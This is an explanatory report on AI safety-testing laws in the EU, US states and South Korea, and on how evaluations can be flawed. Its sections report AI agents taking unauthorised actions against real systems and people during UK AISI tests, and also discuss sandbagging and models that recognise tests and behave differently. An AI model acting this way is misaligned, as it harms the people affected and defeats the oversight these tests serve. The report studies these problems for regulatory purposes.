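# What AI Labs Should Do When Required Safety Tests Are Technically Flawed

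## Which AI safety tests does the law require, and how much does it prescribe?

AI safety tests check whether an AI model can do dangerous things or tends to behave harmfully. Developers, government institutes or private firms run them. For years developers did so voluntarily, but the European Union, South Korea and three American states have since passed laws that require developers of the most capable models to test them, or to publish a testing plan and follow it. The tests are still new, and some measure the wrong thing, miss the danger they are meant to detect, or flag harmless models as dangerous. A developer (or lab) that notices such a flaw can comply anyway, refuse, run a different test instead, object, or add tests of its own.

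A case from July 2026 illustrates the difficulty. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had been measuring the abilities of AI agents, which are models that act through software tools over many steps. During the tests, agents took unauthorised actions against real systems and real people. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the institute recorded nineteen such events in ten test runs. OpenAI and Anthropic also published similar accounts in July. A capability test normally produces a score based on how many tasks the agent solved, and that score need not reflect what else the agent did. If a law required only the score, a developer could run the test exactly as written, report an honest number, and leave out the most worrying thing it had learned. Whether the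 law or the developer would then be at fault depends on how the law describes the test.

### Evaluations and audits

An evaluation measures what a model does. It is narrower than a risk assessment, which sets out the harms that could happen and how bad they would be. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) explains that evaluation checks by experiment whether failures occur, how often and under which conditions.

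Nobody can directly test whether a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, so evaluators use proxy tasks. They may set exam-style questions about laboratory work, or run a human uplift study, in which one group attempts a task with the model's help and another without it. They compare the scores with a threshold that the developer set beforehand. The developer then releases the model, adds safeguards or holds it back.

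The score depends a good deal on how hard the evaluators try. A model that fails a hacking task after one plain prompt may pass it with tools, more computing time, better instructions or further training, so a low score may only mean that the evaluators did too little. Evaluators call this effort elicitation. The glossary of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* defines it as technical work that systematically enhances a model's capabilities and tendencies, so that a test captures the full range likely to be attainable.

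Schwab and colleagues distinguish evaluations, which produce evidence about a model, from audits, certification and conformity assessment, which check whether a claim someone has already made is true. Evaluations include capability tests, uplift studies and red-teaming (deliberate attacks on a model to provoke failures). An auditor can therefore confirm that a company ran the ten tests it promised without judging whether those tests were any good. This distinction matters a lot for a law in Illinois.

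Developers run most evaluations themselves. Government institutes run some, though the British institute has no statutory mandate and tests the models that companies choose to submit. Private evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research also test models before release, under voluntary arrangements.

### Who answers for a bad test

Legal requirements to test come in roughly three forms, and each puts the blame for a bad test somewhere else.

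In a *prescribed test*, a law or standard sets the questions, the metric or both. New York City's law on automated hiring tools and China's question-bank standard for chatbots both do this. The authority that wrote the test is responsible for its flaws. A company that runs the test as written has complied, even if the result means little, and the flaw remains until someone amends the rule.

Under a *quality standard*, the law states how good an evaluation must be and lets the developer choose the test. If the chosen test cannot detect the danger, the developer has failed to meet the standard and cannot blame the flaw on a test the law required.

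A *framework duty* requires the developer to write and publish a safety framework that explains how it assesses and limits severe risks, and to follow it. The developer decides which tests go in the framework, but including a flawed one is not in itself a violation. The developer breaks the law if it departs from the framework or misleads people about the risk.

Neither the EU's AI Act nor the three American statutes name a test that a frontier model must take, so officials have mostly not forced bad tests on unwilling developers of the most advanced models, at least so far. El Filali and Bedar call this restraint deliberate. Evaluation methods change fast and depend on how a system works, so a detailed rule would soon be out of date. But without one, providers must decide what counts as an evaluation while specialists still disagree about it. A company with a product to launch may also choose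 an easy test. A prescribed test would at least be the same for everyone, and an outsider could compare the scores.

### The European Union

Article 55 of the AI Act applies to providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable models on the European market. The Act presumes that a model is in this class once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps), a tenth of the threshold in the American and Korean rules. Since August 2025, these providers have had to evaluate their models with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art" and include adversarial testing.

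The word "standardised" has little specific meaning yet. Schwab and colleagues report that no harmonised standard exists for general-purpose models. Such a standard, a technical one drawn up by European bodies and published in the EU's Official Journal, would give companies that follow it a legal presumption of conformity. Providers instead have the Code of Practice of July 2025 ("the Code"), which they can sign voluntarily as one way to show compliance. According to its opening objectives, adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance" with the Act.

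The Code sets a detailed quality standard. Under Measure 3.2, signatories conduct "at least state-of-the-art" evaluations of a model's capabilities (what it can do), propensities (what it tends to do), affordances (the tools and access it has) and effects. They must examine at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and large-scale harmful manipulation of people. The methods must suit the model and the risk, and some of the testing must be open-ended, to find unexpected behaviour. A fixed capability score like the one in the July 2026 example would not satisfy the requirement for open-ended testing.

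The glossary of the European Commission's Code defines "state of the art" as the forefront of research, which goes beyond "best practice", the method that providers of these models accept as the best available. A signatory therefore cannot defend a weak test merely by pointing out that every other lab runs it.

Appendix 3 contains the rules on quality. Signatories undertake to ensure that each evaluation has three properties:

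- *Internal validity*: the result is as accurate as science allows within the test setting. Evaluators can show this with large samples, with repeated runs under varied conditions, by keeping test questions out of the training data, and by reading what the model actually wrote.
- *External validity*: the result is a fair proxy for how the model behaves outside the test. Evaluators can document how the test environment differs from the real world, and how varied it is.
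- *Reproducibility*: other researchers who use the same data, code and conditions get consistent results.

A test can easily have internal validity without external validity. A biology quiz with thousands of questions, none of them leaked, may measure quiz performance very precisely. But it has no external validity, at least for the weapons risk, if quiz performance is a poor predictor of whether the model can rescue a failing laboratory procedure.

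The elicitation rules set a minimum standard. Evaluators must be at least as good at drawing out the model's abilities as the people who might misuse it in the scenario under study. For example, a test of how much a model helps skilled hackers must draw out at least as much as skilled hackers could. Evaluators must also match the tools and software that customers will use with the model, and minimise the risk of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability during a test.

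Appendix 3.4 of the European Commission's Code also covers staffing and time. Evaluation teams must combine technical skill with knowledge of the particular risk. The appendix lists a PhD or equivalent experience, authorship of a recognised evaluation method, or three years' work in a relevant field as indications of competence. Teams must have adequate access to the model, including, as appropriate, the version with the fewest safeguards. They also need enough staff and engineering budget to find the software bugs and refusals that make capability estimates too low. The Code gives at least 20 business days as an example of enough time for most risks and methods. Schwab and colleagues cite outside evaluators who get days rather than weeks, so if their experience is typical, 20 business days would be much longer than evaluators get now. But the figure is only an example, and a signatory could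 argue for fewer days, especially since the appendix repeatedly uses words like "adequate" and "appropriate" that leave plenty of room for interpretation.

A signatory that knows its test is flawed may breach its commitments by running the test and relying on the result. Suppose its own researchers find that its cyber test stops the model after too few steps to complete any realistic attack, and the company still uses the low score to show that the model is safe. The company has undertaken to ensure validity and to minimise under-elicitation, and it has knowingly done neither. Appendix 3.1 does not state this conclusion explicitly, but it follows from the word "ensuring". A company might contest that reading, though it is hard to see how it could claim to have ensured that a result is valid while knowing that it is not.

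Developers will probably suspect a flaw more often than they are sure of one. Measure 4.1 requires signatories, when deciding whether a risk is acceptable, to leave a safety margin that accounts for possible under-elicitation and for how accurate similar assessments have been in the past. Doubt about a test should therefore make a developer more cautious about release. Signatories must also give the AI Office, the Commission body that enforces these rules, a report on how they scored each relevant evaluation and how they elicited the model, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs. Five samples may well reveal that a model refused every question, but they will not reveal a subtle statistical error.

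Appendix 3's standards of rigour apply to the full assessment that a signatory carries out before it puts a model on the market, and again when certain later conditions arise. Between full assessments, signatories run "lighter-touch" evaluations, such as automated ones, which need not meet Appendix 3. A breach of the Code is not automatically a breach of the Act, because a provider may try to prove compliance with Article 55 in another way.

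### California, New York and Illinois

The United States has no comprehensive federal AI statute, so the binding rules come from the states. The first was the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which the governor approved on 29 September 2025 and whose duties have applied since January 2026. It covers "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning. The heavier duties apply to "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

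The statute addresses catastrophic risk, which it defines narrowly. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded its developer's or user's control.

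A large frontier developer must write, publish, implement and comply with a safety framework. The framework must describe how the company "approaches" ten matters, including the thresholds at which a model's abilities become dangerous, the assessment of models against those thresholds, and the use of third parties. Because the company only has to describe its approach, the statute does not require any outside assessment. When the company deploys a new model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, and disclose how far third-party evaluators took part. No provision requires tests to be valid or reproducible, or to elicit a model's abilities well.

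*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on the Californian law (Ziosi, Singer and colleagues, 2026), describes a dilemma for lawmakers, who can act early and risk entrenching ineffective policies or wait and leave society exposed. Under SB 53, the state trusts companies, which hold much of the expertise, to design their own practices and disclose the evidence, while public bodies gain powers to verify the companies' claims. This approach is sensible if a legislature doubts that it can write a good test, but it works only to the extent that the disclosures let others spot bad tests written by companies.

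The closest thing to a rule on test quality is the ban on "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk and its management. A developer could violate it by citing the result of a biological test it knows is worthless as a sign of safety. The ban exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances, so an honest, reasonable mistake about a test's quality is safe. What the developer knew will matter a great deal, and internal memos criticising a test could become important evidence.

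A Californian developer that finds a flaw in its own test can fix it quickly, because it may change its framework at any time as long as it publishes any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. If the framework commits the developer to the flawed test, the developer should change the framework rather than simply skip the test, because the duty to comply with the framework has no exception for tests that the developer considers useless.

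New York's RAISE Act now follows the same pattern. The governor signed a first version in December 2025 and a replacement in March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The replacement takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies to frontier models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in the state (New York State Senate, 2026). It shares California's thresholds and definition of catastrophic risk, but its wording is slightly firmer because a large developer must describe "in detail" how it "handles" the ten matters. A new office within the state's Department of Financial Services is more important in the long run. It may write rules to implement the act and consider further reporting and publication requirements. The office could one day ask for the details an outsider would need to judge a test, whereas California's framework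 provisions leave the depth of the summaries to the developer.

Illinois went further in early July 2026 with SB 315. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, starting with developers' disclosure statements to the state and protections for whistleblowers. The duties to publish a framework and undergo audits begin on 1 January 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Large developers must then hire an independent third party to audit them every year, an obligation with "no analog in California or New York law" (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*).

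The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version the state senate engrossed, sets fairly strict terms for audits. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the findings. The auditor sees unredacted documents and must have access to people with technical expertise in frontier-model safety. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

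The auditor must establish whether the developer has complied with the act's framework section, which mainly means checking that it has a framework and follows it. The auditor need not test the model. A developer whose framework contains a weak test can therefore expect a clean report if it runs that test faithfully every time. An expert auditor might still point out the weakness, since the auditor must assess internal controls and explain the audit's method in the report, but the act does not require this. The public may mistake "independently audited" for "independently tested".

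### South Korea

South Korea's AI law, translated in CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, took effect with its enforcement decree on 22 January 2026 (International Trade Administration, *South Korea AI Basic Act*). It regulates two overlapping groups of systems. Article 32 sets safety duties for "high-performance" AI, and Articles 33 to 35 cover "high-impact" AI, a category of sensitive uses that includes assessing schoolchildren (Stimson Center, *South Korea's AI Basic Act*). A model counts as high-performance only if it used at least 10^26 operations in training and meets further criteria, including one on state-of-the-art technology (ZwillGen, *A Window into South Korea's AI Basic Act*).

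South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT published guidelines on Article 32 the day the act took effect. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Science and ICT released artificial intelligence safety assurance guidelines*, they tell companies to identify, evaluate and mitigate reasonably foreseeable risks across a system's whole lifecycle, and to keep monitoring it. This puts Korea closest to a quality standard, because companies must evaluate the risk and not just describe their practices. The ministry may have to decide whether a badly designed test counts as an evaluation at all. *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* (Yoo, 2025) reported that the ministry had promised flexible enforcement and a temporary suspension of fines.

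### How rare a binding test is

Such laws are rare. In an August 2026 survey, Schwab and colleagues read the primary legal texts of nineteen countries and the EU and recorded every provision on evaluating or verifying general-purpose AI. They left out the United States and China because they wanted to know how places without a frontier developer govern such models. They found 136 provisions in sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions. Only six were binding law, and only four of those required an evaluation. Two of the four, Article 55 of the EU's AI Act and Article 30 of the Korean act, apply to the company that built the model. The other two cover conformity assessments that the AI Office performs itself and audits of AI in Brazilian courts.

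Even two may be too high a count. The paper's abstract states that no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on a model developer, which conflicts with the count in its chapter on evaluation. The discrepancy may arise because the Korean duties fall on "AI business operators", which include companies that deploy AI as well as those that develop it. The survey is a working paper, and its data stop at 30 July 2026. Adding the American statutes would not raise the number by much, because they bind a company to its own framework.

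Self-assessment is the most common arrangement. Of the 136 provisions, 90 provide for it and 30 provide for assessment by an independent third party, with some allowing either. Most provisions name a type of test but don't specify the benchmark, the threshold or what counts as failure. Safety testing appears in 21 provisions. Human uplift testing, the only method that measures what a model adds to what a person could already do, appears in two, the EU's Code and a British government document on how its institute works.

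## How can a safety test be technically flawed, and how would anyone know?

Because most of these provisions leave the benchmark and the threshold open, whoever picks the test also has to notice when it is flawed. A test is flawed when its result does not support the safety conclusion someone draws from it, so the same test can be sound for one purpose and flawed for another.

A flawed test can give false reassurance by passing a dangerous model, or raise a false alarm by failing a safe one. The same flaw can cause either error, depending on whether a high score indicates danger or safety. Suppose the questions have leaked into a model's training data. On a test of hacking knowledge, the model answers from memory and looks more dangerous than it is, but on a test of whether it refuses harmful requests, it may look safer than it is because it has memorised the right refusals. A complaint that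 a benchmark has leaked is therefore incomplete unless it includes which way the leak skews the result.

### Measuring the wrong thing

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the property it is said to measure. Evaluators have often measured hacking ability with capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles solved by exploiting a planted weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, explained why the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) moved away from public puzzles of this kind. They are simpler than real attacks, lack realism, and mostly leave out the monitoring a defender would have in place. A model could excel at them and still fail to hack a company's network. AISI now builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks with several operating systems, a realistic layout and defensive tools.

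The best evidence on how common such problems are comes from *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), an Oxford-led review of benchmark papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search cut the initial 46,114 papers to 2,189, and a language model screened those down to 522. A team of 29 expert reviewers then read these and kept 445, each of which introduced a benchmark or substantially changed an old one. They coded every benchmark on 21 questions about what its designers wanted to measure, which tasks they chose, how they scored the answers and what they claimed.

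Nearly every paper had a weakness. About 78% defined what they set out to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. The reviewers say this was often true of alignment benchmarks, which have targets like "harmlessness". Fewer than one in ten papers used complete real-world tasks. About 12% took all their questions from data that was readily available, and another 27% took some of them from such data. Only 16% gave uncertainty estimates or used a statistical test to compare results. Just over half (53.4%) offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to.

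One example in the review is AIME, an American school mathematics competition that bans calculators, so its questions use numbers that are easy to work out on paper. A high score on a benchmark that reuses those questions therefore does not predict how well a model will handle large numbers.

The review covers academic benchmarks published up to 2024 and leaves out tests that labs release without peer review, so it probably contains few of the dangerous-capability tests that the EU's rules call for. Coding the papers also took considerable judgement. When reviewers repeated the work on 46 of them, they agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), so the exact percentages should be read as approximate. Still, a field in which five out of six new benchmarks come without any statistics is unlikely to produce rigorous safety tests by default.

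### Leaving out the danger

A benchmark can measure something well and still miss the risk that a regulator cares about. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) compared six popular benchmarks, containing 194,955 questions, with the abilities and tendencies that the EU's Code tells developers to look for. The largest, MMLU, has exam questions in 57 subjects, and the others cover social bias, common sense, difficult reasoning, popular misconceptions and expert knowledge. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, sorted every question into the Code's categories and could put a question in several. On a sample of 597 questions that human experts had also labelled, the model's labels agreed well with the experts' (kappa was 0.75 for abilities and 0.82 for tendencies).

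Averaged across the six benchmarks, 61.6% of the relevant questions concerned a model's tendency to hallucinate, which means stating falsehoods as fact, and 31.2% concerned unreliable performance. No question at all tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy or improve itself, or do AI research. Prandi and colleagues then grouped the categories under the Code's four main risks:

| Risk in the Code | Questions with some link to it | Questions on the dangerous ability itself |
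|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 171,846 (88.2%) | 642 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 3,396 (1.7%) | 17 |
| Cyberattacks | 1,595 (0.8%) | 31 |
| Loss of control | 844 (0.4%) | 16 |

Even the 88% for manipulation mostly reflects questions that don't test manipulation. It depends heavily on MMLU, where a wrong answer to a factual question counts as a hallucination, but getting a date wrong is not manipulation. Similarly, most of the 844 questions under loss of control come from philosophy exams and test knowledge of ethical theories.

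The zeros are not very damning, though, because nobody designed these six benchmarks to detect dangerous abilities such as self-replication. Developers have separate tests for weapons and cyber risks, which, as Prandi and colleagues acknowledge, they often run confidentially with outside evaluators. The question totals are also inflated, because MMLU's 115,700 questions include roughly 100,000 practice questions that don't affect a model's score. But the study supports its main conclusion that a developer could not meet the Code's requirements with the benchmark scores labs usually publish.

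### Leaked and worn-out questions

When test questions end up in the training data, a model can recall the answers instead of working them out. This can happen without bad faith, since labs gather much of their training text from the web, where benchmarks circulate freely. Bean and colleagues note that scores dropped significantly when researchers tested models on new questions similar to those in GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, which probably means that the models had seen the originals.

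A benchmark can wear out even if nobody leaks it. Once the best models answer almost everything correctly, their scores bunch together at the top and the benchmark stops telling them apart, which researchers call saturation. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, put both effects into one formula. A question of difficulty θ, which models of capability c attempt, has a discriminating power of

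d = φ(θ − c) × (1 − z)

Here φ is a function with a single peak at zero, and z measures, from 0 to 1, how far the question has leaked or developers have tuned their models to it. A question separates two models best when its difficulty is close to their level, because both will get a much easier question right and a much harder one wrong. A question that has leaked completely (z = 1) can't separate them, even if its difficulty matches their level.

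The working paper's formula is an assumption, not a measured result. It also implies that as models improve, only top experts can write hard enough questions, which would make tests expensive to write. The paper's evidence that such experts are scarce comes from micro1, a company that supplies them and has an obvious interest in the answer. The basic pattern still shows up clearly in recent cyber tests.

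A test can be too hard to show a difference between two models. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, compares that OpenAI model with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges against Sol's 14%, 30% of the medium ones against 15%, and 39% of the hard ones against 17%. Neither model solved any of the "Elite" challenges, so an evaluator who had run only those would have seen two equally harmless models.

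A test can be flawed because it is too easy. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can exploit software vulnerabilities. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the same model scored 39.0% on a version rebuilt from vulnerabilities of the previous three months. Some of the gap may be due to memory, since a model is less likely to have read about recent vulnerabilities during training. But the rebuilt test may simply be harder, since it was made because the old one no longer distinguished between models. The two scores alone are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

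### The exemption for "similarly safe" models

Saturation has a legal consequence in the EU. Signatories of the Code must normally have independent outside evaluators test a model for each systemic risk. Under Appendix 2.2, they can skip this for a given risk if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a safe reference model. Roughly, a safe reference model is one that was on the market before the Code appeared or that has already had acceptable results in a full assessment.

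To qualify, the signatory must have found no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant "light-weight" benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error. The signatory must also know of no difference between the models that could foreseeably raise the risk, and have no other reasonable grounds to expect an increase.

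Suppose a developer uses GPT-6 Astra as the reference model and builds a successor that is twice as good at exploiting software. Both score 100% on ExploitBench, the maximum, so the successor would meet the benchmark condition however capable it was. The rebuilt version could have shown the improvement, because the reference model scored only 39% on it.

The Code has some protection against this. Benchmarks must be at least state of the art, a phrase the Code ties to the forefront of research, so a benchmark on which the leading models all get full marks arguably does not qualify. Signatories must also leave a safety margin wide enough for measurement error. The exemption leaves the developer's own evaluations in place, so a company whose staff have watched the new model break into harder targets knows of a difference and cannot honestly claim the exemption.

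The weak point is the word "known", because how much a developer knows depends on how hard it has looked, and the exemption removes the outside evaluators who might have found a difference. The signatory has to justify its claim in its report to the AI Office, so an official at least sees it. But two equal scores look reassuring. The official would have to ask whether the benchmark left the new model room to score higher, and would need scores from a harder test to find out.

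### Weak elicitation, and too little time or access

Weak elicitation is easy to mistake for inability. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the institute's hardest cyber range so far, a simulated company network called Zero Energy. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes AISI's caution that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, a larger allowance of text to read and write, or different prompting.

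Giving a model only one attempt per task can also understate what it can do. Bean and colleagues describe an experiment with repeated trials in which the best scores came from outputs that the model rarely produced. The model could do the tasks but would probably fail on any single try, and a patient attacker would try more than once.

Time limits matter more as models work for longer. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the median run on Zero Energy took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and GPT-6 Astra 42.6 hours. If AISI had stopped each of GPT-6 Astra's eleven successful runs after 40 hours, it would have recorded at least six of them as failures. Eleven runs of that length, one after another, would take almost three weeks. An evaluator who has the model for only a few days must pay to run many copies at once or cut the runs short, and cutting them short produces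 false reassurance.

Evaluators also depend on the developer for the right access. AISI tested these models with their cyber safeguards switched off. If the safeguards had been on, refusals could have hidden an ability available to anyone who later bypassed the safeguards. Evaluators without the training data cannot check it for leaked questions, and without the model's full reasoning they will struggle to tell whether the model was unable to do a task, refused, or deliberately underperformed.

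### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. If a model behaves better when a situation looks like a test, evaluators may learn little about how it will behave with customers. In the system card for GPT-6 Astra, the safety document that accompanied the model, OpenAI acknowledges that evaluation awareness limits what its alignment tests show.

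A larger test does not solve this problem, because even ten thousand scenarios that all look artificial only give a more precise estimate of how the model behaves in artificial scenarios. Evaluators can look in the model's written reasoning for signs that it suspected a test, but OpenAI also reports that GPT-6 Astra's monitorability, roughly how well an observer can work out what a model is doing, is lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's. This check may therefore become less reliable as developers' need for it grows.

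A model's ability to recognise that it is being tested mostly affects tests of how it tends to behave. A model that breaks into a simulated network has shown that it can do so, whether or not it knew the network was fake. A failure to break in is harder to interpret, because a model that recognises the test might fail on purpose.

### Too few trials

Language models respond differently from one run to the next, so every score is a sample. Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed one of AISI's ranges in 3 of 10 attempts, and a later version in 6 of 10. If the two versions were equally good, a gap at least that wide would still occur by chance about 37% of the time (Fisher's exact test). Ten attempts each on that range are therefore too few to show whether the later version is better, though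 it may well be, since it also solved a second range that no previous model had solved. AISI has since released optstop, a tool that keeps running trials where the uncertainty is high and stops where the estimate is precise or stable enough.

A test with no failures is especially easy to misread. Suppose that a developer sends a model 500 harmful requests and the model refuses them all. If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failure is (1 − p)^500. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

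(1 − p)^500 = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 0.006, or 0.6%

If a model passes all 500 trials of a safety test, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/500, or 0.6%. Statisticians call this shortcut, 3/n for n trials without a failure, the rule of three. A perfect score on 500 trials therefore cannot rule out 6,000 failures in a million similar requests. To lower the bound to one in a million, the developer would need about three million trials without a failure. Even then, the bound would hold only for requests like those in the test, and a determined attacker looks for different ones.

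The same arithmetic explains why successes are more informative than failures in a test of dangerous abilities. GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in all 12 runs, which implies, with the same 95% confidence, a true success rate of at least 78% under those conditions. Twelve failures would still be compatible with a success rate of 22%, which is enough for an attacker who can try five or ten times.

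### What a pass is worth

How much a pass should reassure anyone depends on how many dangerous models the test catches. Take 1,000 models, of which 100 (10%) are dangerous, and a test that every safe model passes. If the test catches 60% of the dangerous models, 40 of them get through along with the 900 safe ones. The chance that a model which has passed is dangerous is then

40 / (40 + 900) ≈ 4.3%

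If the test catches only 10% of dangerous models, 90 of them pass, and the chance that a passing model is dangerous is 90 / (90 + 900), or about 9.1%, down from 10% before the test. The developer has done all the work of testing and can truthfully say that its model passed, but it knows hardly more about whether the model is dangerous than it did before.

False alarms make a failing result less reliable. Suppose the test also wrongly flags 5% of the 900 safe models, or 45. If it catches 60 dangerous models, 43% of its alarms are false. If it catches only 10, 82% are false. A developer that complains about false alarms from the weaker test has a reasonable complaint, but that test also misses 90 dangerous models.

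These inputs are invented, and nobody knows what share of real models is dangerous. The catch rate is easier to investigate because evaluators can try the test on cases where they already know the answer.

### How flaws come to light

An agent that does nothing is a good known case because it should fail almost every task. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites a study of ten popular benchmarks for AI agents in which do-nothing agents passed 38% of the airline booking tasks. Such an agent can pass when the correct outcome is to leave the booking unchanged. The same study found flawed tasks in seven of the ten benchmarks. For a safety test, evaluators can instead train a dangerous ability or a bad habit into a model and see whether colleagues who don't know about it can find it. If the colleagues find six out of ten planted flaws, evaluators can estimate the catch rate at roughly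 60%. The estimate is rough because a planted flaw may be easier or harder to find than one that arose by itself.

Evaluators can find other problems by rerunning a test with slightly reworded questions. If the score changes, the test is partly measuring the wording. Graders, whether people or models, also need to be checked for consistency. Of the 55 papers on agent evaluation that Caban surveyed, 26 reported no measure of whether graders agreed more often than they would by chance. Caban chose the papers to cover the main kinds of failure, so the proportion across the field could be lower.

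Some flaws don't show up in the scores, and evaluators find them only by reading what the model did. AISI's December report disclosed one in a test where the models were supposed to start outside Zero Energy's protected systems and break into its outward-facing computers first. According to AISI's technical report, quoted by Zorz, a mistake in a router's settings let the models fake connections that seemed to come from inside the network. They could use these to skip the first stage and reach protected services directly, including the servers that control user accounts. They still had no passwords, but as Thesis9 explains, they effectively started as an attacker who already had a foothold inside the network.

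The error is visible in the record of the route the models took, but not in the tally of 12 out of 12. Even with the error, the result supports the serious conclusion that these models can take over a hardened network from a foothold inside it. It does not show that they can get in from outside. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version of the range.

AISI also listed features that made the attack easier than a real one. For example, no security team was watching the network, and AISI had to turn off a Windows protection for technical reasons. But it noted that better tools or bigger budgets could improve the models' results. These details let readers judge which conclusions the test still supports, which they couldn't do from the score alone.

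However, reading transcripts is getting harder. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. That is as long as several hundred novels, and although much of it is probably text that the model read more than once, nobody is going to read it all for every run. Evaluators have to read samples or have another model read the transcripts, in which case they need to know how good that model is at spotting problems.

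If all of this fails, events outside the test may reveal the flaw. In July 2026, AISI was comparing an existing range with a new one, using seven models in 122 runs, when agents acted against real people and systems. Mobile Europe reports that the institute's security team detected unusual data transfers from its research systems on 28 July, and that an investigation then uncovered the agents' behaviour. Incidents after release can also reveal a flaw, if a model that passed the test goes on to cause the harm that the test was meant to predict. But learning this way is slow and harmful, and for catastrophic risks the first incident may itself be the catastrophe that everyone wanted to prevent.

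### Who notices first

The developer is often the first to notice a flaw in a test. It can search its training data for leaked questions and rerun the test as often as it likes. It also usually knows which prompts and tools get the best performance from its model. Outside evaluators get some of this access and information temporarily, if the developer agrees.

The developer also has a strong commercial incentive to show that a test blocking its product is invalid, but none to discredit a test its product has passed. Regulators should therefore expect to hear much more about tests that wrongly fail products than about tests that wrongly pass them, whichever is more common.

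Suppose a law had banned the release of any model that took over the range. OpenAI could have pointed to the misconfiguration of Zero Energy's router and asked the regulator to throw out the result. The complaint would have been accurate, but also extremely convenient for OpenAI. (Thesis9 notes that OpenAI had in fact already put GPT-6.2 Astra in the top category of its own cyber-risk scale two weeks before AISI published.) The regulator would not need to work out the company's motives, because it could have the router fixed and the test run again.

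## What goes wrong when a company complies and does no more?

The simplest response to a flawed test is to run it as written, report the result and do no more. One advantage is that outsiders can compare results when every developer takes the same test under the same conditions, even if the test is biased, as long as the bias is about the same for everyone. For example, a cyber test that cuts every run short will understate what all the models can do, but the most capable one will probably still come first. If one developer quietly gives its own model longer runs, outsiders can no longer fairly compare its result with the others.

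Compliance also leaves a public record, and outsiders may need that record to find the flaw. Researchers could pick out the faults in New York City's audits of hiring software only because some companies had published them. A company that refused to publish because the audits were poor would have been right about the audits, but it would have given the researchers nothing to examine.

Exempting companies that consider a test unsound would also treat companies unequally, because it would mostly benefit those with the best scientists and lawyers. It would also let each company decide its own duties.

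These are good reasons to run the test and publish the result, but not to believe it. People who have to pass a test also tend to make its results less believable over time.

### Goodhart's law and symbolic compliance

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once a government uses it for control. People now apply this observation, known as Goodhart's law, to any measure that becomes a target. A test score reflects the property that the testers care about, plus some features peculiar to the test. While nothing depends on the score, it may track the property fairly well. Once a licence or a product launch depends on it, companies look for the easiest way to raise it, which is often to work on those peculiar features rather than improve the product. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues,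 2024), a study of New York's hiring law, notes that the problem is worst near a cut-off, where a small adjustment changes the outcome.

The sociologist Lauren Edelman described a slower process that can happen without a score. She studied how American employers responded to the civil rights laws of the 1960s, which banned discrimination but said little about what an employer had to do to prevent it. Employers set up equal-opportunity offices, written policies and grievance procedures, which personnel managers and lawyers spread from firm to firm. In time, judges came to treat the existence of these measures as evidence that an employer had behaved fairly, often without asking whether they worked. Edelman called these measures symbolic structures, and argued in *Working Law* (2016) that employers had used them to shape the meaning of the law they were supposed to obey. Employers did not need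 to capture the regulator (steer it toward the industry's interests) to have this influence.

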